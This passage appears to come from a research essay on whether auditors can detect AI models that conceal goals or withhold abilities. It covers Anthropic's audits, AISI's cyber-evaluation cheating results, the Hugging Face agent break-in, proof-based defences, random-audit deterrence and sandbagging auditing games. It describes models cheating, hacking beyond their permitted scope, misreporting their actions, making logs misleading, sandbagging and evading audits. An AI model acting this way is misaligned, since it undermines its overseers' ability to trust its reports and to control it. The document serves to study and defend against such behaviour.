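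A different flaw in the tests could make models look worse at hiding than they are. The secret is in the prompt, and a model may reveal it even if it would not reveal a goal learned in training. Anthropic describes a better test, in which researchers would train a hidden goal into a model and then see whether it could keep that goal secret during realistic work. Anthropic had not run this test on Mythos Preview.

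### The audit that missed

A more direct way to estimate the detection rate is to audit models with known flaws. Pan's second reason for doubt is that Anthropic's most recent attempt failed. The company had trained a model organism to put bugs into code, but only once the model had worked through several separate sessions sharing an external memory file. The auditors did not find the behaviour. The researchers had not trained the model to conceal it or avoid mentioning it, although they had picked a behaviour that would be hard for an audit to detect.

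A model could plausibly have such a file, since software agents that work on long projects often keep notes for later sessions. A test that starts each session from scratch will never reproduce this condition. In terms of the query-counting argument, the trigger was absent from the tests but could become common in use.

Anthropic replies that the result is consistent with its earlier claim that an audit may miss behaviour that seldom or never occurs in audits or in pilot use. Its employees weren't using models in a way that would have triggered the flaw, so it would have done no harm unless their habits changed. Anthropic's monitoring programs also detected the bad behaviour and the data used to train it.

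This is a reasonable defence of the overall risk rating, but anyone who makes it concedes the point about the audit. The defence also depends on working habits staying the same, and companies often change their AI tools. Monitoring training data helps only when the fault is visible in the data. Anthropic itself lists ways misalignment could arise without leaving such a trace, including through harmless-looking examples that together teach a bad habit.

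Its earlier exercises went better. In the 2025 hidden-objective game, investigators found the model's flaw. An automated auditor identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly, and one of the three it missed quietly put less effort into research. The same method rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than their normal counterparts. In another exercise, a human and an automated auditor together identified three models trained to undermine Anthropic and did not flag two that hadn't been.

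If the missed model is included, the auditors caught 15 of 19, or 79%. At that detection rate, a clean audit would lower a 5% prior to about 1.1%. But the rate is probably lower for a model that is trying to hide, since ten of the 19 had only written instructions to misbehave and the researchers had not trained the three would-be saboteurs to conceal anything. Detection was also lower for the *AuditBench* models with more training against confession.

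### How the argument changed over the summer

Anthropic (2026) again rated the alignment risk "very low" in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, it raised the rating to "low". According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

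The August report breaks the argument into eight claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the first as the most important and quotes it as "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Several later claims treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that none occurred, which is sound only if a model could not have misbehaved in secret. As thezvi notes, Anthropic lists misjudging covert capabilities among its worries and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

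The models' capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

thezvi thinks the first claim is probably true for now and will become less so. His sharper criticism concerns whether anyone would notice. In 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic's models had access to the open internet that nobody had intended, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. The company did not discover this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The models had not needed to hide anything. A low ability to conceal raises the detection rate only if someone is looking in the right place.

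He also questions the distinction between what the August report calls pervasive misalignment, which shows up across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment. He points out that a model that misbehaves whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it would count as context-dependent.

### Failing to disclose without a plan

A model with no hidden goal can also mislead an auditor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cyber evaluations and published the results in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or the task was not meant to allow. The models had to hack into a simulated computer system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters, and nobody prompted them to cheat.

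All five models did so in some of their 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models in AISI's evaluations cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the evaluation software for answers. One model faced a task that was impossible because of a configuration error. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and this set off a security alert. The measured cheating rates are lower bounds, since the AI monitor AISI used to find cheating may have missed some. The rates did not rise with the models' capability, which AISI takes as a sign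 that training methods matter more.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. Often a model described the action accurately but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules, and it does not infer any intent to deceive. The models also often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

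These results give some support to average-case audits, because the cheating was frequent and AISI caught it with an AI monitor and human reviewers. At Mythos Preview's rate of cheating, an auditor who can recognise cheating needs only 37 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor who relied on the model's admissions would need 76 runs if the model admitted half of its cheating at random.

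But the omissions may not be random. A model that regards some shortcut as permitted may never report it, however many runs the auditor asks about. The argument that hiding is hard doesn't cover this case. The password and side-task tests measure how hard it is for a model to suppress something it would otherwise reveal, and a model that doesn't regard its action as worth mentioning has nothing to suppress. An auditor who has shown that a model is bad at deception therefore still can't assume it will report everything, and has to check its account against records of what it did.

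### What would call for worst-case audits

People who hold this view need to be able to say when it would stop being true. Anthropic says it is likely to redo its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the result, and that many findings could make the present assessment inapplicable. But it doesn't say what level of concealment would require a different auditing method.

The clearest reason to start worst-case audits would be the discovery that a released model had passed its audit, evaded monitoring and pursued a hidden goal across many tasks. One confirmed case would refute the claim that present models can't do this. But the better a model hides such a goal, the less likely anyone is to discover it, so waiting for a confirmed case is a poor policy.

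Auditors can look for earlier evidence in model organisms, which are models with planted goals. The main premise, that present systems hide poorly, would fail if such a model could keep its goal secret during realistic work. Anthropic described a test of this but did not run it. The premise would also fail if model organisms with coherent goals regularly got past both the audit and the monitoring. The model organism with the memory file got past only the audit.

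A threshold set in advance would make this harder to explain away. An auditor who starts with a 5% suspicion and wants a clean audit to bring it below 1% needs a detection rate of about 81%. To show that rate with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to catch 15 models with planted flaws in a row, all of which hide their flaws at least as well as the model under examination. As of April 2026, only one of Anthropic's major exercises had used a flaw that the company had extensively optimised to be hard to discover.

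## The case for relying on proof, repair and records instead of detection

Detection rates matter only when an auditor's job is to find the flaw, and some researchers propose giving auditors a different job. No efficient search can find a well-made cryptographic backdoor, but a client may still be able to correct the model's answers, demand a proof of each one, or keep records that the model can't alter. An auditor who uses one of these methods doesn't need to know where the flaw is, or whether there is one.

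### Repairing a model without finding the fault

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that a client can remove a backdoor nobody has located, much as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model classifies 90% of returns correctly, but its supplier has built in a hidden list of favoured people whose returns always pass. The authority can't find the list, so it needs a way to judge a favoured person's return without relying on the model's answer for that return.

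The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. For example, a program might add numbers modulo n, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock, but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, even if the program gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly. If the user repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers, the most common answer is wrong only about 1% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

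A backdoor is harder to correct than random errors, because the attacker decides which inputs are wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar method still works when the correct answer is close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus a constant. To find the answer at an input x*, the client does the following:

1. Draw two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each of them, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs.
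2. Get the model's answers at these two inputs.
3. Extend the straight line through the two answers to x*.
4. Repeat with new random inputs and take the median of the results.

The attacker can corrupt only a small share of inputs, because the client would notice poor average accuracy. If 4% of inputs are corrupt, at most 8% of the pairs contain a corrupt input. The median of 25 results can be badly wrong only if at least 13 of them come from such pairs, which happens about once in 90 million times. Randomised smoothing, an older defence that combines the model's answers at inputs close to x*, fails here because an attacker can corrupt everything close to x* with almost no effect on average accuracy.

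The client needs no correct examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of variables, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as variables are added. But extending a line magnifies small errors. With 100 variables, the theorem guarantees an answer within one unit of the truth only if the model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. Even then, the attacker can push the answer anywhere within that range. A refined version removes any systematic push if the noise in the true data is harmless and the client has some correct examples.

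Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to curved relationships, described by polynomials, but the error is magnified much more. For a cubic in 100 variables, it can grow by a factor of more than 700 million, even ignoring a constant.

A different repair applies to yes-or-no functions that combine a few strong parity patterns, as shallow decision trees do. Each pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". The client queries the suspect model only to find out which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correct examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns, so the backdoor has essentially no influence on the repaired model. However, for a tree that checks up to seven of 128 inputs, the suspect model may be wrong in no more than about one case in 590,000. The tax authority's model is wrong on one return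 in ten, which is far too often to meet this requirement.

The client can measure the model's average accuracy with ordinary tests, but it has to assume that the true relation between inputs and answers has the required form. The supplier doesn't control that relation, so the attacker can be allowed to choose the triggered input. The trigger had to be random in the game that Christiano and colleagues analysed, because the attacker there chose the clean function.

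The method stops working when the right answer to one question can't be calculated from the right answers to random others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for functions with no structure, repairing a model takes about as much data as training a new one. The theorems don't cover language models, partly because nobody has a formula that derives the right response to a request about explosives from the responses to unrelated prompts. All the proofs also assume that inputs are uniformly random, and uniformly random text is gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real systems. Developers try to repair language models by retraining them, for instance to stop them from withholding abilities, but without a comparable guarantee.

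### Making the untrusted party prove its claim

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding. The proof system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover will convince the verifier of a true claim, either always or with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

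Soundness covers every possible prover, including one that has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power, so the verifier doesn't have to check whether the prover is honest. If the soundness error is one half, a verifier that runs the protocol 20 times with fresh random questions, and accepts only if every run succeeds, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false claim.

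*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a client that buys a trained model from a company. The company claims that the model's error rate is close to the lowest that any model of a given type could achieve. The client can easily measure the model's error rate, but 15% might be excellent or poor, depending on the lowest rate achievable. Finding that lowest rate could take as much data as training a model.

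Suppose a lender wants a single credit-score cutoff for approving loans. A company offers one that is wrong for 8% of past borrowers and claims that no cutoff does much better. As proof, it reports that 7% of past borrowers scored below 500 and repaid, while another 7% scored above 600 and defaulted. A cutoff of 500 or more would have wrongly rejected everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff would have wrongly approved everyone in the second. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 7% of past borrowers, and the lender can check both percentages with a modest random sample.

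Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to functions that combine d separate cutoffs. Learning such a function takes on the order of d examples, while verifying one that someone else has learned takes on the order of √d. With a million cutoffs, verifying takes roughly 1,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The verifier's guarantee is looser, allowing an error rate of up to about twice the best possible, but learning to that standard still takes nearly d examples. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of functions for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning.

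Another of their protocols shows how a verifier can use a prover it doesn't trust. The verifier needs the true function's values at inputs it chooses, but only the prover can look them up. The verifier therefore mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own random examples. The prover can't tell which questions these are, so if it lies often enough to matter, the verifier will probably catch it.

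These proofs concern a model's average error, so they are a poor defence against concealment. A backdoor that affects one input in a million changes the average error by at most one in a million, so the company could still prove that a backdoored model is nearly as accurate as possible.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap by requiring a model to prove each answer. After giving an answer, a self-proving model responds to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was correct.

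The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. The model can prove this by supplying two more numbers, −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462, and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. Now suppose that a trigger makes the model answer 7 instead. That also divides both numbers, but no whole-number multiples of 1,071 and 462 add up to 7, because every such sum is a multiple of 21. The verifier will reject the answer whatever proof the model offers, so the backdoor can leave the client without an answer but can't make the client accept a wrong one.

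Soundness holds for every input, but the model's ability to prove its correct answers is measured only as an average across inputs. If the verifier accepts its answers on 95% of typical inputs and the soundness error is 1%, at least 94% of its answers are correct. When the verifier rejects an answer, the client may have to try again or find another model. Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model: having it imitate exchanges that the verifier accepted, or reinforcing its own attempts when the verifier accepts them.

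An auditor of a self-proving model has to check the verifier, a comparatively simple program, instead of a huge set of weights. But someone has to write the verifier by hand for a particular definition of a correct answer. Such definitions exist for arithmetic and for mathematical proofs in a language that computers can check, but nobody has written one for "this advice is not manipulative" or "this model has no hidden goal". Amit and colleagues allow for questions with several right or approximately right answers, though the developer must still specify a rule for scoring them. The proof also covers only the answer, so a software agent could prove that its arithmetic is correct while using its network access for something its developer had forbidden.

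A person could act as the verifier where no such program exists, but would make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. A reviewer who misses one false step in ten will accept an argument with a single false step 10% of the time, and more often if the model learns which steps the reviewer tends to skim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier as well, so it wouldn't have to be written by hand, but the auditor would then have to find out whether the trained verifier can be fooled. The paper also notes that a related approach, building proofs from a model's internals, gives stronger guarantees but doesn't yet scale to the problems the paper studies.

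### What a developer can prove about a training run

Repeating a large training run to check it is infeasible, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) observes. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that the developer ran a specified program on specified data, but these general-purpose proofs are often impractical. Researchers have also shown how a developer can prove a model's score on a particular test without revealing the weights.

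Goldwasser and colleagues point out that these proofs can confirm a computation was correct without showing that the data were good. If an employee added poisoned examples to the training set, the proof would correctly show that the model was trained on them. Even clean data and a faultless run can produce a bad model. *Refereed Learning* (2025) finds the same limit in much of the related research, which mostly verifies that a particular learning algorithm ran rather than how well an opaque model performs.

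Even so, such a proof would tie the developer to one dataset and one program, so a dishonest developer could no longer train on one dataset and show the auditor a different, clean one. The auditor would still have to examine the data for anything suspicious.

### Records that survive an attempt to hide

Ordinary logs of an AI agent's actions come with no mathematical guarantee, and an agent with enough access may be able to change them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses the economics of law enforcement to work out when random audits can still deter misconduct. The working paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, models an agent that can comply with its instructions, violate them, or violate them and spend effort on hiding it. The developer audits tasks at random and trains the agent on an objective that includes a penalty for any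 violation the developer finds.

A simplified example shows why more auditing can lead to better-hidden violations. Suppose an agent gains 3 points from a violation and loses 10 if caught. An audit catches an open violation 90% of the time. If the agent hides the violation, it loses 1 point but lowers that chance to 20%. The agent chooses between violating openly and hiding the violation based on which has the lower expected loss, and complies if both expected losses exceed the 3-point gain.

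| Share of tasks audited | Expected cost of violating openly | Expected cost of violating and hiding | The agent's choice | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 | Violates openly | 9% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.4 | Violates and hides | 4% |
| 40% | 3.6 | 1.8 | Violates and hides | 8% |

Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% deters agents that would gain between 0.9 and 1.4 points from a violation. But the chance of catching an agent that still violates falls by more than half, and even four times as many audits don't restore it to its original level. An auditor who saw detections drop might wrongly conclude that nearly all the agents had started to comply. Gans and Holden also show that a persistent violator may do more harm to outsiders as auditing increases.

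To deter the agent completely, the share of tasks audited has to be at least

(gain − cost of hiding) / (chance that an audit catches it × penalty)

for every way of violating, with a hiding cost of zero for an open violation. In the example, hiding is the harder option to deter. It requires (3 − 1) / (0.2 × 10) = 1, so the developer would have to audit every task. With a penalty of 1,000, auditing 1% of tasks would be enough. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

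- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out before it acts whether the developer will audit the task.
- The developer can raise the penalty beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

If hiding erases all the evidence, the fraction's denominator is zero and no penalty or audit rate is high enough. The developer then has to make hiding burdensome enough to outweigh the gain from the violation, or reduce that gain. Better still, it can keep evidence where the agent can't erase it, such as in logs the agent has no permission to change. Market Business News suggests such logs, among other controls, in its summary of the work.

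Heavier penalties don't help if the agent can find out whether an audit is coming. Suppose it gives up 0.3 points to find out, then violates only when no audit is coming. On average it gains 3 points times the share of tasks that escape audit, minus the 0.3. To remove this gain, the developer would have to audit at least 90% of tasks, however severe the penalty. A developer that relies on rare audits therefore has to keep its choice of tasks to audit secret and unpredictable, and shouldn't leave that choice to an AI agent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), agents told to send about 1% of requests for human review, at random, often chose none or followed a pattern that a sender could learn and use to avoid review.

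The penalty is the most doubtful part of the model. A developer can write a penalty of any size into an AI system's training objective, whereas people can lose only so much money or liberty. But Gans and Holden concede that a penalty in the objective need not change how the agent ranks its options. Training might teach the agent to avoid misconduct, or only to avoid the kinds that the developer caught during training. The results are predictions about an agent that weighs costs and benefits correctly, and nobody has yet tested them on real AI systems.

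### The Hugging Face incident

Gans and Holden apply their model to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In internal OpenAI tests, AI agents had to exploit certain security weaknesses and submit the strings of text they found, called flags. The agents escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Many agents had already obtained the flags by unauthorised means but continued to attack other systems. A published description of the benchmark had led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended weakness, and they looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's grading program contained no such check. Some developed ways to make records of their actions misleading.

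The penalty condition failed because the agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so an honest agent could expect no credit. With nothing to lose, an agent would do at least as well by making an unauthorised attempt as by stopping, and better if it had any chance of getting away with it. If stopping had earned 30% of the credit, cheating would have been the better choice only for an agent with more than a 30% chance of success.

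Agents that thought OpenAI had already disqualified them had nothing left to lose. Reducing the penalty for an agent that admits a breach may encourage disclosure, but it can also weaken the deterrent against the breach. Gans and Holden suggest a further penalty for continuing after a breach. This can resolve the conflict if the further penalty is large enough and the agent can't easily continue without leaving evidence.

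The secrecy condition also failed. OpenAI had fixed its grading method in advance, so the agents could gain by learning how it worked. According to Gans and Holden, the independent investigation found that the agents searched for login details largely for that purpose. The evidence condition held, at least for the main violation, because the evidence of that violation survived the known attempts to alter it.

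This account fits the facts, but Gans and Holden already knew those facts when they wrote it, so the incident doesn't test their model. The incident also can't show whether the agents weighed penalties as the model assumes or had simply learned in training to keep going until they had a flag.

Auditors also have to read the records that survive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material. OpenAI, the company under investigation, also controlled how fast they could work, because they had to ask it repeatedly to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

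### Who has to supply the information instead

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody still has to supply the information the auditor no longer looks for. A client who repairs a model has to know what form the correct answers take, and may need correct examples from a source other than the supplier. The developer of a self-proving model has to define correctness precisely and train the model to meet that definition. An auditor who relies on records needs someone to run logging systems that the agent can't reach, keep the audit choices secret, and store everything until an investigator has read it.

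The exchange can still be worthwhile, because some information is much easier to obtain than a hidden trigger. An expert can check a short verifier program line by line, and a company can test whether an agent can write to a log. But someone has to do this work in advance. An auditor can test a finished model at any time, but can't recover a log that nobody kept or turn a general chatbot into one that proves its answers.

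The objection is most serious when the developer is the one hiding something. A sound proof still protects the client, because soundness holds against a dishonest company as well as a faulty model. Records offer much less protection. The developer in Gans and Holden's model wants to catch misconduct and runs the audits itself, but a dishonest developer could edit the logs, choose which tasks to audit or set no penalty. Someone else, such as a cloud provider or an embedded assessor, would then have to hold the records, and the auditor would need evidence that the developer had handed over everything.

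## Whether an auditor can recover abilities a model withholds

Retraining has worked well against sandbagging, in which a model hides part of its ability during an evaluation, but nobody can yet repair a language model in a way that is mathematically guaranteed to work. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so they could release a sandbagging model with too few safeguards.

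### What a low score can mean

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking exercises. It may be unable to solve more. It may have the ability but respond badly to the auditor's prompts or tools, which is called under-elicitation. Or it may be sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. All three explanations fit the same score, and another 1,000 exercises of the same kind would only measure that score more precisely.

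The auditor can learn more by making a change that wouldn't help a model without the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. An auditor testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

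If the score jumps after a change too small to teach the skill, the model already had the ability. That doesn't show that it was sandbagging, since a better prompt can help an honest model too. To tell whether it was, the auditor needs other evidence, such as mistakes a weak model would not make, signs of deception in the activations, or written reasoning in which the model plans to fail. If no change the auditor tries raises the score, the model may lack the ability, or the auditor may not have found the right change.

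### Password-locked models

Researchers began testing these ideas on purpose-built models in 2024. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models can underperform on request, specifically on tests of dangerous abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They trained a strong model to give strong answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. Researchers can use the password to measure exactly how much ability a model is hiding and how much of it someone without the password can recover. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

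### The sandbagging auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could find models that withhold abilities. In each game, a red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. The other models, which were benign, could score no more than 5 points below the models the red team had started from, and a referee checked that they showed no signs of bad intent. The red team could train harmless oddities into any model to mislead the blue team. The red team could also train models to get past black-box methods, but not to defeat tools that read activations.

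The blue team had the weights and the test results. It was not allowed to try to identify the original models or compare the five with one another, because a real auditor may have only one model to examine. It could compare each with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that it knew to be benign.

To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. It also needed a legibility score of at least 4 out of 7 from the referee for its evidence against each accused model.

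The first game was a trial, and the red team made only a token effort. The red team left the three benign models unmodified. One sandbagger, Tarun, was trained on code that the red team had asked other models to spoil, and the other, Beren, was trained on the genuine mistakes of weaker models. The blue team had 40 person-hours and relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts.

The blue team found errors in Tarun's code that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and put the probability that Tarun was sandbagging at 91%. Beren also looked suspicious, partly because it claimed that ice is a mixture of gases, but new prompts improved its scores only inconsistently, and the team put its probability of sandbagging at 49%. The team gave the three benign models 15%, 15% and 30%. If any figure above 50% counts as an accusation, the team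 was right about four of the five models. It still did not win, because Beren was a sandbagger and the team had to give it a probability of at least 90%.

In the final game, the red team tried to win. The blue team had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with permission. The table gives the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging, as of the end of each phase.

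| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

Without training the models, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test where it wasn't. The team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". After training the models, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence figures because it needed to reach 90% to win.

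Cedar went undetected because its mistakes were realistic. The red team had trained this 70-billion-parameter model to match the next-word probabilities of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, unless the password came first. Neither people nor AI tools found anything suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

Yew had the opposite problem, because the blue team mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. Yew was a copy of the team's own trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, and the team expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable. An AI tool that read transcripts similarly suggested that Baobab, which scored 49.9% on a science test, had aimed for a score that looked neither weak nor strong.

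Changing the prompts misled the team further, because many prompts, some unrelated to the task, raised benign models' scores as much as sandbaggers'. Probes did better, giving Cedar consistently higher deception scores than the reference model. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the blue team relied on them little because it couldn't confirm what the probes were measuring.

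The red team had only one turn in each game, and a detector that works once may fail later. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) report that the AUC of one text-based detector fell from 0.978 to 0.560 once the hiding side adapted to it. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

### What the comparison measures

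Without training, the blue team spent four times as many hours on the final game as on the trial, but its correct verdicts fell from four to one. With training, and six times the trial's hours in total, it reached two correct verdicts. Serious concealment clearly made the job harder, but these figures don't measure how much more work is needed to overcome it. The team still lost after 240 hours, and nobody knows how many would have been enough. The time limits also excluded the hours it spent preparing its methods before each game, and the tests and most of the team's members changed between games.

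The blue team caught exactly one of the two sandbaggers in all three attempts, but the number of benign models it wrongly accused varied. It accused none in the trial, three without training, and two with training. The final game therefore mostly measures how hard it is to recognize that a model is benign when someone has made it look like a sandbagger.

A dishonest developer has little reason to do that to other companies' models, but ordinary models can also behave oddly. In the trial, the blue team's transcript tool flagged Davor, an unmodified model, 73 times, more often than it flagged either sandbagger. An auditor therefore needs stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

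The samples are also tiny. Catching one sandbagger out of two is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate from about 1% to 99%. The fall from four correct verdicts to one may be due to chance. If every verdict in both games were equally likely to be right, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five.

Testing more models would not fully solve this problem. The red team designed its models to be difficult, so a detection rate measured on them would apply only to opponents of similar skill. A blue team also can't replay a game once it knows the answers, and Taylor and colleagues had no second team. They present the games as a way to find out how methods fail and offer no quantitative guarantee.

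### Why removal is easier than detection

The blue team's most useful method was to train each suspect model on a single correct demonstration. For each model and test, the team took a transcript of a stronger model solving a problem from that test that the suspect model struggled with. The team then trained the suspect model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the version that scored best.

This training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Cedar scored higher than it did with its password. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, although the researchers found this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train any model on those exercises. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, as the most widely adopted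 way to recover hidden ability.

The same training sometimes improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstration's moves. A gain could also overstate how much ability a model had been hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking exercises, but its password raised its score by only 13, so most of the gain was not hidden ability. Keeping the best of several versions also inflates every model's score, since chance alone easily moves a score on 100 questions by five points.

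A gain is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, while the lack of one is good evidence against it. Suppose one demonstration raises the score by 10 points or more in nine out of ten sandbaggers and three out of ten benign models, and the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging. A gain that large raises the probability only to 25%, while a smaller gain or none lowers it to 1.6%.

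For many purposes, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging or merely under-elicited. The choice of safeguards depends on what the model can do, and training gives a better estimate of that in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the tested task. Detecting sandbagging still matters, because a company that knows its model hid an ability has reason to distrust its other evidence about that model.

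Training to remove sandbagging also has to affect the task where the model sandbags. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model almost everywhere, so undoing this on one test mostly undid it on the others. One demonstration from the science test raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on tasks that gave it software tools. Its password was the layout of the tool descriptions, and indenting them by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked its ability. Oak was not sandbagging on ordinary reasoning, so training on a demonstration of it had nothing to undo. That training raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but left its hacking score unchanged.

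This failure misled the blue team, which lowered its suspicion from 93% to 49% after training Oak on reasoning and programming brought no improvement on the hacking exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training could release locked abilities other than the one trained, even those with a different password, but the task they trained on was itself locked.

The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier research. The refusals almost disappeared, but most test scores fell.

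### Training with a weak supervisor

An auditor may not have a stronger model to write demonstrations. Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied whether a supervisor weaker than the suspect model could still recover its abilities. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes the experiment. A red team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A blue team tried to recover the model's abilities using ten verified answers and two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare the model for them. The tasks were olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming.

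Training the withholding model on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of its performance, even though many of those answers were presumably wrong. When Llama supplied the answers instead, recovery in mathematics fell to 40%. Training on just ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, almost always failed when the blue team used it alone. When a weak supervisor did the scoring, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, so its scores rose but its accuracy did not. On the ten questions with verified answers, the model couldn't fool the scorer, but it tried correct answers so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking.

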